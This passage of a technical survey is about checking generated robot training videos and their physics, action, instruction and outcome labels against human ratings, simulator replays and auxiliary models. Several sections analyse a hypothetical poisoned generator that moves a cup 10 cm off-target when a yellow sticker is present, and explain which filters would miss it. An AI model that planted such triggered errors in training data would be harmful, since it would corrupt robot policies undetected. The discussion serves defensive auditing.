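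Testers score physical plausibility in several ways. *Learning Explicit Physical Parameter Control and Benchmarking for Video Generation* (2026) uses a checklist of questions about overlap, gravity, continuity and deformation, and scores each clip by the share of questions it passes. *WBench* (2026) uses a single rating for realism and physical sense. Its developers trained the judge on about 6,000 generated videos, each rated by three people. *PhysVista* (2026) tests judges on rating clips from 1 to 5 and on choosing the more plausible of two clips. Comparing clips is less sensitive to how strictly a judge uses the scale, but a laboratory that wants to discard bad clips still needs a cut-off.

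DreamGen Bench, which Jang and colleagues used to compare video models, rates physics by averaging the scores of two AI judges. One is VideoCon-Physics, a model from the original VideoPhy benchmark, trained to score clips from 0 to 1. Jang and colleagues found that its training hadn't covered clips with several camera views or a wide range of robot scenes, so they added a general model, Qwen2.5-VL. The version of NVIDIA's Cosmos that they tuned on robot recordings scored between 59.4 and 73.0 out of 100 on four sets of tests. The human ratings reported with these scores measure how well the videos follow instructions, not their physics. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the judges sometimes hallucinate, especially about physical realism.

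### How well judges agree with people

In *RoboJudge*, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on robot clips. They collected 800 videos of robots and human hands from ten generators. One person rated each clip from 1 to 5 for adherence to physics, another reviewed the rating, and an expert settled the final score. They then gave the clips to 29 existing automated judges and trained one of their own.

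| Judge | Correlation with human physics rating | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJudge-9B, trained for this task | 0.645 | 43.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.611 | 24.5% |
| Seed 2.1 Lite | 0.590 | 38.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.505 | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.489 | 33.4% |
| Cosmos 3 Nano Reasoner | 0.256 | 15.5% |
| VideoPhy-2's judge | 0.152 | 29.0% |
| VideoCon | 0.095 | 15.0% |

Random guessing on the five-point scale would give the same rating as humans 20% of the time. VideoCon is related to the judge in DreamGen Bench, and its score suggests that judges built for general video are of little use on robot clips. Gemini 3.7 Flash ranks the clips fairly well, but its ratings are typically off by about 1.4 points, so a cut-off that works for human ratings wouldn't work for its ratings.

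Ma and colleagues trained a general model as a judge on about 12,000 videos, which raised its correlation with human ratings from 0.379 to 0.645. On the separate VideoPhy-2 benchmark, however, the trained judge's correlation for physics was only 0.346. A laboratory that uses such a judge on a new type of scene should therefore check it against human ratings again.

Judges sometimes miss obvious errors. GPT-5.5 overlooked duplicated stickers and extra hands, and another judge missed a cloth that changed shape abruptly and hands that vanished. Judges also tend to score generously. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the vision-language model gave full marks to 73.7% of clips, while 15.5% received full marks on the measured scores.

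One possible explanation is that judges see too few frames. *WBench* samples its videos at two frames per second, so a cup that falls for a quarter of a second may appear in the air in one frame or none. But sampling is not the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5's overall correlation with human ratings stayed at about 0.62 whether Ma and colleagues showed it two, four or eight frames per second.

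Narrower questions seem to work much better. Cui and colleagues asked judges about specific conditions, such as which of two objects landed first, and compared the answers with existing annotations or the state of a simulator. GPT-6.1 Sol matched the reference score exactly in 95.3% of videos. In *AxE* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 87% of 578 pairs of events. These results also come from newer models and easier cases, so they don't prove that narrower questions caused the improvement. Still, "does the cup move before the fingers touch it?" is probably a better question for a judge than "is this clip physically plausible?"

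Checks based on measurements have had fewer independent tests. Le Thien and colleagues report that their robot measurements agreed with human labels on faulty clips 25.8% better, in relative terms, than the strongest vision-language models did. This advantage may be inflated, because the team set the cut-offs using human labels. The figure of 0.84 from Chen and colleagues has a similar weakness, because they chose some settings by checking which agreed best with people. The choice made a large difference. In one test, raising the confidence required to detect an object from 0.10 to 0.50 cut the correlation from 0.601 to 0.132.

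How well automatic scores agree with human ratings also depends on the rule. Chen and colleagues' automatic scores had a correlation of 0.825 with human ratings for conservation of energy, but only 0.125 for object permanence. With 15 clips per rule, these figures are very uncertain. Even so, a tester shouldn't assume that the software will detect a vanishing cup just because a person would easily notice it.

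### How current generators score

Cui and colleagues tested eight generators on balls, ramps, pendulums, liquids, light and other simple systems. They scored each measured ratio by dividing the smaller of the measured and correct values by the larger, so a perfect ratio scores 1. In the free-fall example, an object that fell at constant speed would score 0.5. The table shows their motion and energy results for five of the generators. The first column comes from an automated judge, and the others come mainly from measured ratios.

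| Generator | Event obeys physics (1–5) | Motion of one object (0–1) | Comparison between objects (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 3.50 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| MiniMax-H3 | 3.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Cosmos 3 Super | 2.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Wan 2.2 | 2.72 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Cosmos-Predict 2.5 | 2.43 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Laboratories that want to adapt a generator to their own robot mostly use open models, which are weaker than the leading commercial models, Seedance and MiniMax. Even the two commercial models make different objects behave too much alike. If one pendulum should have twice the period of another, the typical Seedance result would correspond to a ratio of about 1.26, and the typical MiniMax result to about 1.12. A policy trained on such clips might learn that a heavy door and a light one need about the same push, although nobody seems to have tested this.

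Chen and colleagues find a similar gap between looks and mechanics. Among models given a starting image, Seedance 2.5 had the highest score for mechanics and conservation laws, but that score was only 29.0 out of 100, compared with 96.8 for matching the prompt. Most models did worse on scenes with robots, hidden objects, clutter or a moving camera. The absolute scores may be unreliable. Every model scored between 1.00 and 1.19 out of 5 for rotation speed, which could mean that all of them rotate objects badly or that the measurement is too noisy for the test's tolerance. Running real clips through the same test would show which explanation is right.

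In *RigidBench*, Jain and Wu (2026) gave eight models the first frame of a simulated scene and compared their videos with the simulation. Free fall produced the largest error in 3D position for every model, although it had the fewest objects of any task. A mistake early in a fall affects every position after it. Models whose frames looked more like the simulator's also had larger position errors, with a correlation of 0.89. A video can differ from the simulation and still be physically possible, so these errors overstate the number of physical violations.

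When Jain and Wu trained the 5-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2 on 5,000 simulated clips, its position error fell by about a fifth, while the usual measure of image similarity hardly changed. Le Thien and colleagues tested nine ways to speed up three robot world models and found that some kept the picture quality but made the robot's geometry less accurate. A laboratory that switches to a faster version of its generator should therefore repeat the physical tests, even if the clips look the same.

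### Errors that pass

Trackers can hide the faults they are supposed to reveal. They learn from scenes where objects keep their shape, so they may reconstruct a solid cup from frames in which the cup briefly melts. Le Thien and colleagues warn that standard 3D estimators can smooth over errors in generated geometry. Errors in estimated depth also made many real recordings fail on replay in *Dream.exe*, so depth estimates may be too inaccurate to show whether a gripper is touching a cup or is a centimetre away.

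The gripper also tends to block the camera's view at the moment of contact, so neither a tracker nor a judge can detect whether the fingers have closed behind the cup. A second camera helps if the generator produces several views and keeps them consistent. Le Thien and colleagues have a separate test for that consistency, which uses the known camera positions.

Rigid-body rules don't apply to soft objects and fluids. A towel changes shape when someone folds it, so a tester can only use weaker rules, such as that it mustn't stretch much or pass through itself. Some fluid rules are precise, such as the one Cui and colleagues check, that the same liquid settles at equal heights in connected vessels. But for materials and changes of state, Chen and colleagues leave the scoring to a vision-language model, even though such models did poorly in their own comparison. This gap matters for robot training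 because Jang and colleagues used generated clips for folding towels, wiping up liquids and scooping sweets, partly because these tasks are hard to simulate.

Other errors involve forces that don't appear in the image. In the *RoboWM-Bench* clip described earlier, the fingers touch an object without gripping it, yet it rises. This clip would pass the support rule because there is no gap between the fingers and the object. Whether the lift is possible depends on the object's weight, the friction and how hard the fingers press. Chen and colleagues have to specify the mass ratio in the prompt to test whether a collision conserves momentum, because a video doesn't show what things weigh. Replaying the actions in a simulator can expose some of these errors if the simulator has realistic values for mass and friction.

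An attacker can pass all of these tests with a clip that obeys physics. If the arm puts the cup 10 cm too far to the left beside the yellow sticker, the cup stays rigid, the joints stay within their limits, and every residual is within tolerance. A clip in which the arm lets go too early also passes, even on the free-fall test, because the cup still falls four times as far in twice the time.

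## Testing whether the action labels reproduce the motion

Physical tests use only the frames of a clip, so they can't detect a wrong action label. The labels and frames can disagree even when they are synchronised because, as *RynnWorld-Latent* points out, the frames come from one model and the actions from separate software. So the tester has to turn the labels back into motion and compare that motion with the clip.

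### Replaying the labels in a simulator

*RoboCurate*, released in February 2026 by a team mostly from KAIST, a South Korean university, uses a simulator to check action labels. The team generates a clip and infers its action labels with an inverse dynamics model, as Jang and colleagues did. They then run those actions on a simulated copy of the robot and render a video of the result. The simulated robot does what the labels specify, so if it moves differently from the robot in the clip, the labels are probably wrong.

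The team trained a small classifier, which they call a probe, to decide whether two videos show the same motion. Comparing pixels would be useless because one video shows a cluttered room and the other shows a robot at an empty simulated table. V-JEPA 2, an existing video model with 300 million parameters, converts 16 frames from each video into vectors, and the probe uses these to estimate the probability that the motions match. The team keeps clips that score above 0.5.

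To train the probe, they needed pairs of videos with known answers, which they made from real recordings:

- A matching pair is a real video and a replay of the commands recorded with it.
- A time-shifted pair comes from a single recording, but the video and the replay start at least five frames apart.
- A swapped pair combines a video from one recording with a replay from another recording of the same kind of task, such as two pick-and-place runs.

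A tenth of the mismatched pairs are both shifted and swapped. Nobody has to label the mismatched pairs by hand. The probe can't identify them by recognising the task, because both videos in a pair show the same robot doing the same kind of task.

The team kept generated clips out of the probe's training because the labels on those clips may be wrong. If the labeller tends to infer reaches that are too short, for example, the replays will reach less far than the clips. Training the probe on these clips and replays as matching pairs would teach it to accept the kind of error it should detect.

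### What the filter added to policy performance

The main test used GR-1 Tabletop, a simulated benchmark in which a humanoid robot does 24 tasks at a table. The team pretrained a policy on about 3,000 real recordings and 10,000 generated clips, then fine-tuned it on 300 demonstrations per task. Each success rate below comes from 1,200 trials.

| Filter on the generated clips | Success rate |
|---|---|
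| None | 22.7% |
| DreamGen Bench physics judge | 22.8% |
| VideoCon-Physics judge | 23.0% |
| Judge that rates only the arm and hand motion | 24.2% |
| The same judge, then replay with the trained probe | 29.3% |

Real recordings alone gave 15.4%, so even the unfiltered clips helped. The two plausibility filters made almost no difference. Chance often produces gaps of one or two points with this many trials, so the arm-and-hand judge may not have helped either. The full procedure's gain of 6.6 points is too large to be luck in the trials, although training the same policy twice can also give different results. On a second benchmark, DexMimicGen, the filter raised success from 49.3% to 57.6%, averaged over three random seeds.

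The advantage nearly disappeared when the team fine-tuned on 1,000 demonstrations per task. Success rose from 34.0% to 34.6%, a difference well within chance, and fell slightly on the six tasks with articulated objects. Perhaps the extra demonstrations corrected most of what the robot had learned from the bad labels. Checking labels may therefore do little to raise average success for a laboratory with plenty of good recordings of its task, though average success can be high even if the robot makes an error that occurs only beside a yellow sticker.

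The team trained the policy on every generated clip for the first 50,000 of 60,000 pretraining steps. They used only the filtered clips for the last 10,000, because they suspected that data quality matters more late in training. This schedule may raise success rates, but it is a poor defense against a backdoor, because the policy would have trained on any poisoned clips for five sixths of the run.

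On two physical humanoids, the team generated four clips at a time and kept the one with the highest score. Average success over three tasks on the ALLEX robot was 13.9% with real recordings alone, 27.8% with ordinary generated clips added, and 38.9% with the selected clips instead. On the OpenArm robot, the averages over two tasks were 21.9%, 26.6% and 31.3%. The tests were small. For lifting an unfamiliar box, using selected clips instead of ordinary ones raised the number of successes in 32 trials from 3 to 5. *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pretrained robot policy, RLDX-1, whose developers have since adopted the same replay filter.

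### How many wrong labels it catches

To test detection directly, the team also inspected 400 generated clips by hand and found 27 in which the video was accurate but the inferred actions were wrong. The DreamGen Bench judge, which never receives the actions, discarded one of the 27 (3.7%). The replay filter discarded 19 (70.4%).

With only 27 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share caught is about 52% to 84% for the replay filter and about 1% to 18% for the judge. Replay is clearly better at finding this fault, but the share it misses is very uncertain. If the fault were as common in a set of 10,000 clips as in the sample, 675 clips would have it, and the filter would leave about 110 to 330 of them in the training data.

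Any filter can catch more bad clips by discarding more of everything, so it is important to know how many good ones it loses. The team tested the probe on 500 new pairs, of which 400 matched. They report an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.907, which sounds excellent, but guessing would score about 0.80 because four fifths of the pairs match. Their precision figures imply the following rates:

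| Matching pairs kept | Mismatched pairs rejected | The same, with real videos from another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 95% | 87% |
| 50% | 83% | 67% |
| 75% | 58% | 44% |
| 100% | 25% | 0% |

These pairs may be harder than typical labelling errors, since the two halves of a time-shifted pair end at the same moment. Still, the table suggests that a laboratory can't remove nearly all its wrong labels this way without discarding most of its good clips. Discarding more clips seemed to help the policy, whose success rate on GR-1 Tabletop rose from 25.2% to 29.3% as the team raised the cut-off from 0.10 to 0.50, the highest value they tried.

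Small errors are probably the hardest to find. In a ten-second clip, 16 evenly spaced frames are two thirds of a second apart, so the probe could easily miss a gripper that opens a few frames early. The frames are also only 256 pixels wide, so if the picture covers a metre of table, an error of 1 cm is two or three pixels.

To find such errors, a tester can compare positions instead. *KineBench* (2026) tracks the gripper's position and orientation in the video without a learned inverse dynamics model. The tester could use the robot's known dimensions to calculate where the action labels would put the gripper, then subtract one position from the other. The result is an error in centimetres, with a direction, and the tester can average it over many clips as in the physical tests. However, *RoboProbe* warns that the tracker can fail on a distorted robot.

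### What a replay without objects leaves untested

The simulated scenes in *RoboCurate* contain no objects to handle, so the arm closes its gripper on air. The simulation is enough to compare arm movements, but it can't show whether the actions would pick up an object.

The replay therefore can't detect a phantom grasp. If the labels are accurate, the simulated gripper stops where the gripper in the clip does, and the two motions match. The judge that runs before the replay might catch the error.

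The replay also leaves out contact forces. A command to close the fingers to 6 cm grips a cup 6.5 cm wide and leaves a 5.5 cm cup on the table, but the replay looks the same for both. The robot carries no load in the replay, so the tester can't tell whether a heavy pan would make the real arm sag or would slip out of its grip.

A simulator can share the labeller's mistakes. *RoboWM-Bench* pretrains its labeller on simulated recordings because they are easy to produce in large numbers. Suppose the simulated gripper is 1 cm longer than the real one. A labeller trained only on these recordings will infer commands that bring the simulated fingertips to the cup. The replay will look perfect, but the real fingertips will stop 1 cm short. *RoboWM-Bench* reduces this risk by training the labeller further on real recordings. Replaying the robot's original commands also helps guard against it. The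 140 matching outcomes suggest a true disagreement rate below about 2%, at least for the seven tasks tested in carefully rebuilt scenes.

Replay is more likely to expose altered labels than a poisoned generator. If an attacker changes only the labels, so that the video shows the cup going to the right place but the commands put it 10 cm to the left, replay has a good chance of detecting the difference. A poisoned generator draws the arm itself moving 10 cm too far to the left beside the yellow sticker. A labeller that hasn't been tampered with then infers those actions correctly, so the replay matches the video.

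Testers can also replay the actions in a simulated scene that includes the objects. *RoboWM-Bench* reconstructs each object's shape from images, estimates its position and calibrates the simulated camera to match the real one. The simulator then checks each stage of the task. In one test, a version of Cosmos-Predict 2.5 tuned on robot recordings generated clips of putting an object in a drawer. Using the actions extracted from those clips, the simulated robot touched the object in six of ten runs, lifted it in two and completed the task in both of those. All eight failures happened before the robot lifted the object, and a replay in an empty scene might not have revealed them.

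Jiang and colleagues use this stricter kind of replay to keep only the clips whose actions complete the task. It needs a simulated copy of every scene, though, and many laboratories use generated video to avoid building one.

### Using a second model to check the actions

A less demanding test is to infer the actions from the generated video with a second model. *EVO-WAM* (Zhou, Wu et al., 2026) does this for models such as Cosmos 3 that generate the video and its actions together. The team trains a separate inverse dynamics model on recorded data, including failed attempts, since a failed grasp still shows which commands caused which motion. The team then discards a generated clip if the mean squared difference between the inferred and generated actions is too large.

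One experiment compared this check with a full replay that included the objects. A policy started with a 26.9% success rate on seven unfamiliar simulated tasks, then trained for four rounds on its own accepted clips. A vision-language judge first confirmed that each video showed the task completed.

| Additional check on the actions | Success after four rounds |
|---|---|
| None | 43.7% |
| Agreement with the inverse dynamics model | 68.0% |
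| Replay completes the task | 72.7% |

The second model provided more than four fifths of the improvement that full replay gave, without a simulator. One clip it rejected shows a stapler moving onto a weighing scale. The judge accepted the video, but when the team ran the generated actions, the gripper moved towards the scale and left the stapler on the table.

The check also rejected many usable clips. Zhou and colleagues replayed 700 clips to see which worked. The judge alone accepted 197, of which 63 failed on replay. Adding the inverse dynamics model cut the failures to 15, but it rejected 90 more clips, including 42 that had worked on replay. The team acknowledges that the simulator may have caused some of the apparent failures. For training, losing some usable clips to remove most of the failures seems worthwhile, because a laboratory can generate more clips.

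Averaging can hide a brief error. Zhou and colleagues average the difference over all 14 action values and every step of the clip. In a clip of 120 steps, one joint could be wrong by a full standard deviation for 0.4 seconds, and the clip would still pass if everything else agreed. *Seeing Through the Illusion* (2026) uses a similar check to choose between possible actions, but it scores the gripper separately from the arm before combining the scores, so a wrong open or close command is less likely to be averaged out.

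*Seeing Through the Illusion* also warns that a generated video and its actions can agree with each other without matching reality, so the real cup may still behave differently. Two models can also make the same mistake if they learned from the same recordings. Zhou and colleagues' checker started from different pretrained weights than Cosmos 3, which reduces this risk, but both models learned about the robot from the same 43 tasks.

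### Predicting the result from the action

Dynamics preservation can be written as a condition on probabilities. If s is the current state of the scene, a the action and s′ the next state, p(s′ | s, a) should be the same in the generated data as on the real robot. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Verifier*, use Bayes' rule to split this into parts that are easier to check:

p(s′ | s, a) = p(s′ | s) × p(a | s, s′) / p(a | s)

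The term p(s′ | s) measures how plausible the next state is, and a model can learn it from ordinary video without action labels. The term p(a | s, s′) measures how well the action fits the change, which an inverse dynamics model estimates. The phantom grasp shows why a tester needs both. The action fits the arm's movement well, so the second term is high, but the cup rises untouched, which should make the first term very low.

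Their method also uses a forward model (an action-conditioned world model). One model proposes a plausible future state, the inverse model infers an action that would lead there, and the forward model predicts what that action would do. A large gap between the proposed and predicted states suggests that the forward model could learn from that action, so the robot tries it and records the result. Across nine simulated tasks, collecting data this way roughly doubled the forward model's data efficiency and improved the policies trained with it by more than 22%. The team used the gap to choose which data to collect and didn't test it as a filter for generated demonstrations.

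An auditor could adapt the idea by giving a forward model the clip's first frame and inferred actions, then comparing the predicted path of the cup with its path in the clip. Unlike an empty-scene replay, this includes the cup. But a large gap could come from an error in either the clip or the forward model. Liu, Feng and colleagues warn that the forward model is often the least reliable of the three when labelled robot data are scarce. Using the generator's own weights for the prediction would be worse still, because any error in how the generator models cups would appear in both the clip and the prediction.

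The forward model therefore needs its own test against reality. *WorldOracle* (2026) compares the predictions of action-conditioned world models with real executions, and reports that earlier benchmarks didn't do this directly.

A laboratory can also compare the generated transitions with its own recordings. It could group moments where the arm was in a similar position and received a similar command, then check whether the arm moved equally far in the generated clips and the recordings. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* measures the delay between a command and the robot's recorded position on teleoperated data, and an auditor could also look for the same delay in generated clips. These comparisons work best for the arm. They can't establish how a new object should respond, because the laboratory has no recordings of it.

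Some tests check only whether the actions look reasonable. *Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test* (2026) gives generated video to an inverse dynamics model trained only on real recordings, and treats plausible, executable actions as evidence that the video is realistic. But a video of a phantom grasp can also yield executable actions. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier system, EVA, that rewards a video generator when the inferred actions are smooth and stay within speed and acceleration limits. This should make the clips easier to execute, but an auditor would learn less from testing the same limits because the generator was trained to meet them.

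### Starting from known actions

*Repurposing Video Diffusion for Embodiment-Aware Robot Data Synthesis* (Ye, Xue and colleagues, 2025) avoids inferred labels by creating the robot's trajectories before the video. Its system, AnchorDream, starts with 50 human demonstrations of a task. It moves key points, such as the place where the gripper closes, and joins pieces of the demonstrations into new trajectories. It then renders the robot alone following each trajectory, and a video model fills in the objects and the room. This also gives the video model much less freedom to distort the arm.

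In the RoboCasa kitchen simulator, adding 300 AnchorDream clips per task raised average success from 22.5% to 30.7%. Running the same trajectories in the full simulator, with correct objects and physics, gave 33.3%. On six real tasks with 20 trials each, success rose from 28% to 63%. Training only on AnchorDream's 300 clips per task gave 24.8%, compared with 20.6% for 10,000 DreamGen clips per task. This suggests that reliable actions help a lot, but the comparison is only approximate because the two teams trained different policies.

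Even when the actions are held fixed, the generated scene can be wrong. In one early clip, the generator drew a bowl in a sensible place on the table, but the robot later poured apple slices somewhere else. The generator had worked on one section of the video at a time, without information about where the arm would go next. Ye and colleagues now give it the whole trajectory, and removing that information cut success from 30.7% to 26.6%. A replay would not have caught the misplaced bowl because the arm followed its commands exactly, so the tester would have to check the bowl's position.

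Albaba, Li and colleagues, in *NIL*, let the robot find its own actions. They generate a video of a robot walking and use reinforcement learning to train a simulated robot to move in the same way. At each moment the reward is

R = S_v + S_M + P

where S_v is the similarity between the two videos according to a video model, S_M is the overlap between the robot's outlines in the two videos, and P is a penalty for jerky or unstable movement. The policy practises inside a physics simulator, so it can't copy a movement that the simulator doesn't allow.

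On a Unitree H1 humanoid, the policy scored 396.1 out of 400, about the same as a method trained on 25 motion-capture recordings (393.5). The score measures speed and stability, and a policy trained with the penalty alone reached 363.6, so the score is weak evidence that the robot copied the video closely. On the smaller Unitree G1, the motion-capture method scored higher, 393.4 to 356.9. All the results come from simulation, so an error in the simulator's physics could pass into the policy. A harmful movement that is physically possible would also earn a high reward if the video showed it.

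### Why a judge was enough for RIGVid

*Robotic Manipulation by Imitating Generated Videos Without Physical Demonstrations* (Patel, Mohan et al., 2025) got good results with only a vision-language judge as a filter. This seems to conflict with *RoboCurate*, where plausibility judges made almost no difference.

RIGVid generates a video of a human hand doing the task in the robot's actual surroundings. The judge looks at four frames and decides whether the hand carried out the instruction. If it didn't, the system generates another video, up to five in all. Software then estimates depth in each frame and tracks the object's position and orientation, using a 3D model the team made by scanning the object beforehand. The real robot picks up the object with a grasp chosen by separate software and moves it along the same path.

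Patel and colleagues tested four tasks with ten videos each. Filtering raised success from 80% to 100% for pouring, from 60% to 80% for lifting a lid, from 50% to 90% for placing a spatula, and from 20% to 70% for sweeping. They report that the filtered videos worked about as well as real videos of people doing the tasks. With 40 trials per source, a true difference of 15 percentage points could easily go undetected. The real videos also went through the same tracking software, so the result doesn't show that the filtered videos work as well as teleoperated robot demonstrations.

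RIGVid's generator often produced videos in which nothing moved or the hand did the wrong thing, and a judge can recognise those failures from four frames. *RoboCurate*, by contrast, had already compared every clip with its instruction and rewritten the instructions that didn't fit, so its plausibility judges had fewer obvious failures to remove. They couldn't detect the wrong action labels that remained.

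RIGVid also doesn't infer motor commands, so it can't get them wrong. The robot chooses its own grasp on the real object, so a phantom grasp in the video does little harm. The robot also tracks the object as it works. If the object strays more than 3 cm or 20 degrees from the planned path, the robot goes back and tries again, whereas a policy trained on a wrong label has no comparable way to detect the mistake.

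Human hands may have helped too, since generators have trained on far more footage of people than of robots. In *RoboWM-Bench*, actions extracted from Wan 2.6's videos put an object in a drawer in 80% of trials when the video showed a human hand, and in none when it showed a robot arm.

RIGVid's other results support checking actions. Patel and colleagues tried four other methods of extracting the object's path from the same generated videos, and average success ranged from 7.5% to 67.5%, compared with 85% for their own tracker. Errors in estimated depth caused all but one of the failures that remained with their tracker. A laboratory that labels RIGVid's videos with an inverse dynamics model would therefore still need to check the labels.

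## Checking instruction, outcome and safety labels

A clip can obey physics and have accurate action labels but still have a wrong instruction, outcome label or safety label. In the tuple D = (V, ℓ, A, y), y stood for both outcome and safety, but a tester should treat them separately, because a robot can complete a task unsafely or fail at it without causing harm.

| Label | Question it answers | Usual source |
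|---|---|---|
| Instruction | What did someone tell the robot to do? | The generator's prompt |
| Outcome | Did the robot do it? | A vision-language judge, a simulator replay, or an assumption that the clip matches its prompt |
| Safety | Did the robot break a safety rule? | A judge, or nobody |

The safety violations that Liu and colleagues list include collisions, forbidden contact and unsafe distance.

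### Why the prompt makes a poor label

Copying a label from the prompt is easy, but the label is correct only if the generator did what the prompt asked. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether generators show a failure when they should. They changed actions that would normally succeed, for example by loosening the grip, releasing the object early or tilting the wrist. For generators that take text, they described the failure in the prompt instead. They measured how often the video showed the task failing.

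Kling 3.0 Omni, a commercial model, completed every ordinary task but showed the failure in only 35.9% of the failure tests. The six configurations that take motor commands scored between 12.8% and 48.7%. Wan 2.1 had the highest score, 87.2%, perhaps partly because it also failed at many ordinary tasks, completing only 58% of them. Small differences mean little because the percentages are consistent with only about 40 test cases per model, and automated judges did the scoring.

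Yang and colleagues call this tendency optimism bias and attribute it to training data that contains few failures. Further training on a humanoid robot's recordings raised one model's task completion from 14% to 92% but lowered its score for showing failures from 48.7% to 23.1%. A laboratory that prompts a model for dropped cups and labels every result a failure could therefore mislabel many successes.

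Other inputs are no safer to copy as labels. A driving model may receive a map and boxes showing where the cars should be, but generate the cars somewhere else. An attack called PhysCond-WMA also tampers with such inputs.

The alternative is to take the label from the video, although the model that does this can also be wrong. The *RLDX-1 Technical Report* describes using a vision-language model to find clips whose motion departs from the instruction and to write new captions for them. *ReShoot* (2026) instead changes the appearance of real recordings, for example by turning a black bowl into a red metal one, and rewrites the instruction from the intended change. The paper argues that recovering the change from the generated frames would add a second source of error. This seems reasonable when the motion comes from a real recording, though someone should still check that the bowl turned red.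 The intended task is a much less reliable guide to what the video shows when the generator invents the motion.

### Finding clips with the wrong instruction

In *Auditing Instruction—Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations*, Holk, Takanami and colleagues (2026) look for demonstrations in which the robot does something sensible but the instruction describes another task. In one example, the instruction is to place a bottle in a box, but the robot seems only to pick the bottle up. The motion looks normal, so checks for failed or jerky movements won't find the error.

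Their method, Multimodal Probabilistic Fusion (MMPF), compares each demonstration with others in the dataset. It treats the head camera, the wrist camera and the robot's own readings as separate sources of evidence:

1. **Turn each recording into vectors.** An existing video model, Cosmos-Embed1, produces one vector for each camera's video. A small network does the same for the joint readings and actions. The team trains this network on the dataset without showing it any instructions, so it can't learn the wrong ones.
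2. **Look at the neighbours.** For each source, the method finds the 30 most similar demonstrations and counts their task labels, giving closer neighbours more weight. This gives a probability for each task, p_near(y).
3. **Look at the averages.** The method also computes the average vector of all demonstrations with a given label. The closer the demonstration is to a task's average, the higher the probability p_avg(y).
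4. **Combine the two.** The probability from source m is p_m(y) ∝ √(p_near(y) × p_avg(y)), so a task needs support from both.
5. **Weigh the sources.** Each source gets a weight r_m = 1 − H(p_m) / log C, where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, and C is the number of tasks.
6. **Compare the result with the label.** The final probability is p(y) ∝ Π p_m(y)^r_m. If the most probable task differs from the given label, the method flags the demonstration and proposes that task as a correction.

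The weights prevent a blocked camera from determining the result. With two possible tasks, a camera whose view gives probabilities of 90% and 10% gets a weight of 0.53, while one whose view gives 60% and 40% gets only 0.03.

The team tested the method on two sets of real recordings after giving 30% of the demonstrations a wrong instruction. The Table set has 1,260 demonstrations of a robot focusing on, approaching, picking up and placing a mug or a paper. The Bottle-mug set has 2,980 demonstrations of picking up and placing bottles and mugs. F1 combines the share of flagged demonstrations that were mislabeled with the share of mislabeled demonstrations that the method flagged. Correction accuracy is the share of correctly flagged demonstrations for which the method proposed the right task.

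| Method | F1, Table | Correction accuracy, Table | F1, Bottle-mug | Correction accuracy, Bottle-mug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMPF | 94.3% | 94.9% | 91.8% | 97.9% |
| Confident Learning (flags labels that a trained classifier finds unlikely) | 78.3% | 85.6% | 66.8% | 67.2% |
| Retrieval (compares the video with the instruction text) | 79.9% | 73.3% | 54.9% | 49.6% |

On Bottle-mug, MMPF found 99.2% of the wrong instructions. Its F1 is lower because that score also covers demonstrations in which the operator neglected the head camera, and MMPF found only 30% of those. In simulation, F1 ranged from 88.9% to 100% across eight tests, and every proposed correction was right.

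The results are impressive, but the tests used real and simulated demonstrations, not generated ones. A generated clip has no joint readings, so the third source would have to rely on actions inferred from the same video. The method also assumes a fixed list of tasks, with several demonstrations of each and mostly correct labels. If a generator shows the robot doing the wrong task in every clip with a yellow sticker, a clip's nearest neighbours may all have the same wrong label, and only the task averages could then reveal the error. Comparing generated clips only with real recordings would help, except for behaviours the laboratory has never recorded.

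### Correcting labels or deleting clips

Holk and colleagues also trained real robots on the Table data. They either deleted the flagged demonstrations or kept them with the proposed instruction.

| Treatment of flagged demonstrations | Success on all tasks | Success at placing |
|---|---|---|
| Left unchanged | 73.8% | 50% |
| Deleted | 78.8% | 40% |
| Given the proposed instruction | 90.0% | 65% |

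The team says deletion did worse because it also throws away good examples of movement, which hurts most in tasks that need precise control. That is plausible, but the placing results come from 20 trials each, so the difference between 40% and 65% is five successes. Overall, with 80 trials each, the 95% intervals for deletion (68.6% to 86.3%) and correction (81.5% to 94.8%) overlap slightly.

Correcting labels helps only if the new labels are accurate. On Bottle-mug, MMPF's corrections raised success from 62.5% to 77.5%. With Confident Learning's corrections, about a third of which were wrong, success was 60.0%.

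Laboratories can replace generated clips, so correcting their labels matters most when the generator keeps failing at one kind of task. The movement itself must also be sound, because a clip with a phantom grasp is a bad example with any instruction.

Standard tests can miss the benefit of cleaning instruction labels. On LIBERO-Object, a simulated benchmark, deleting the flagged demonstrations changed success from 86.2% to 83.2%, well within the uncertainty. The policy could often guess the task from the objects in the scene. When given instructions that didn't match the familiar scene, a policy trained on the uncleaned data grasped the familiar object instead of the requested one in 40.3% of trials, compared with 14.3% after cleaning.

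### Labelling what the clip shows

In *FailureGen*, Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala (2026) of NVIDIA deliberately generate videos of robot failures. They start with a recording of a failure, such as a two-armed robot dropping a reel of electronic components. They transfer the robot's motion to a different scene, taken from a successful recording, and a version of Cosmos 3 generates the video. The same motion can have a different result in the new scene, where the robot might miss the reel altogether or keep hold of it, so they can't assume that a clip shows what they intended.

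The team therefore labels the events visible in the generated video. Several vision-language models process overlapping series of frames from all the cameras and propose a type, start time and end time for each failure. Other passes check these proposals and search for missed events. When the models' answers conflict, the system examines the frames more closely and sends unresolved cases to a person. Human reviewers also check the generated videos.

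In the industrial task, the team made 108 attempts to transfer a failure and selected 75 clips that showed one. Of these, 69 showed the intended failure and six showed a different one. Labels copied from the original recordings would have been wrong for those six clips (8% of the 75) and for any of the 33 unselected attempts in which the robot succeeded.

Across all their generation experiments, the team removed 9.8% of the industrial clips as unusable, and 11.2% of the clips based on ViFailback, a public dataset of robot failures. These rates don't measure wrong labels, because a clear video of the robot succeeding counts as usable even if the team wanted a failure.

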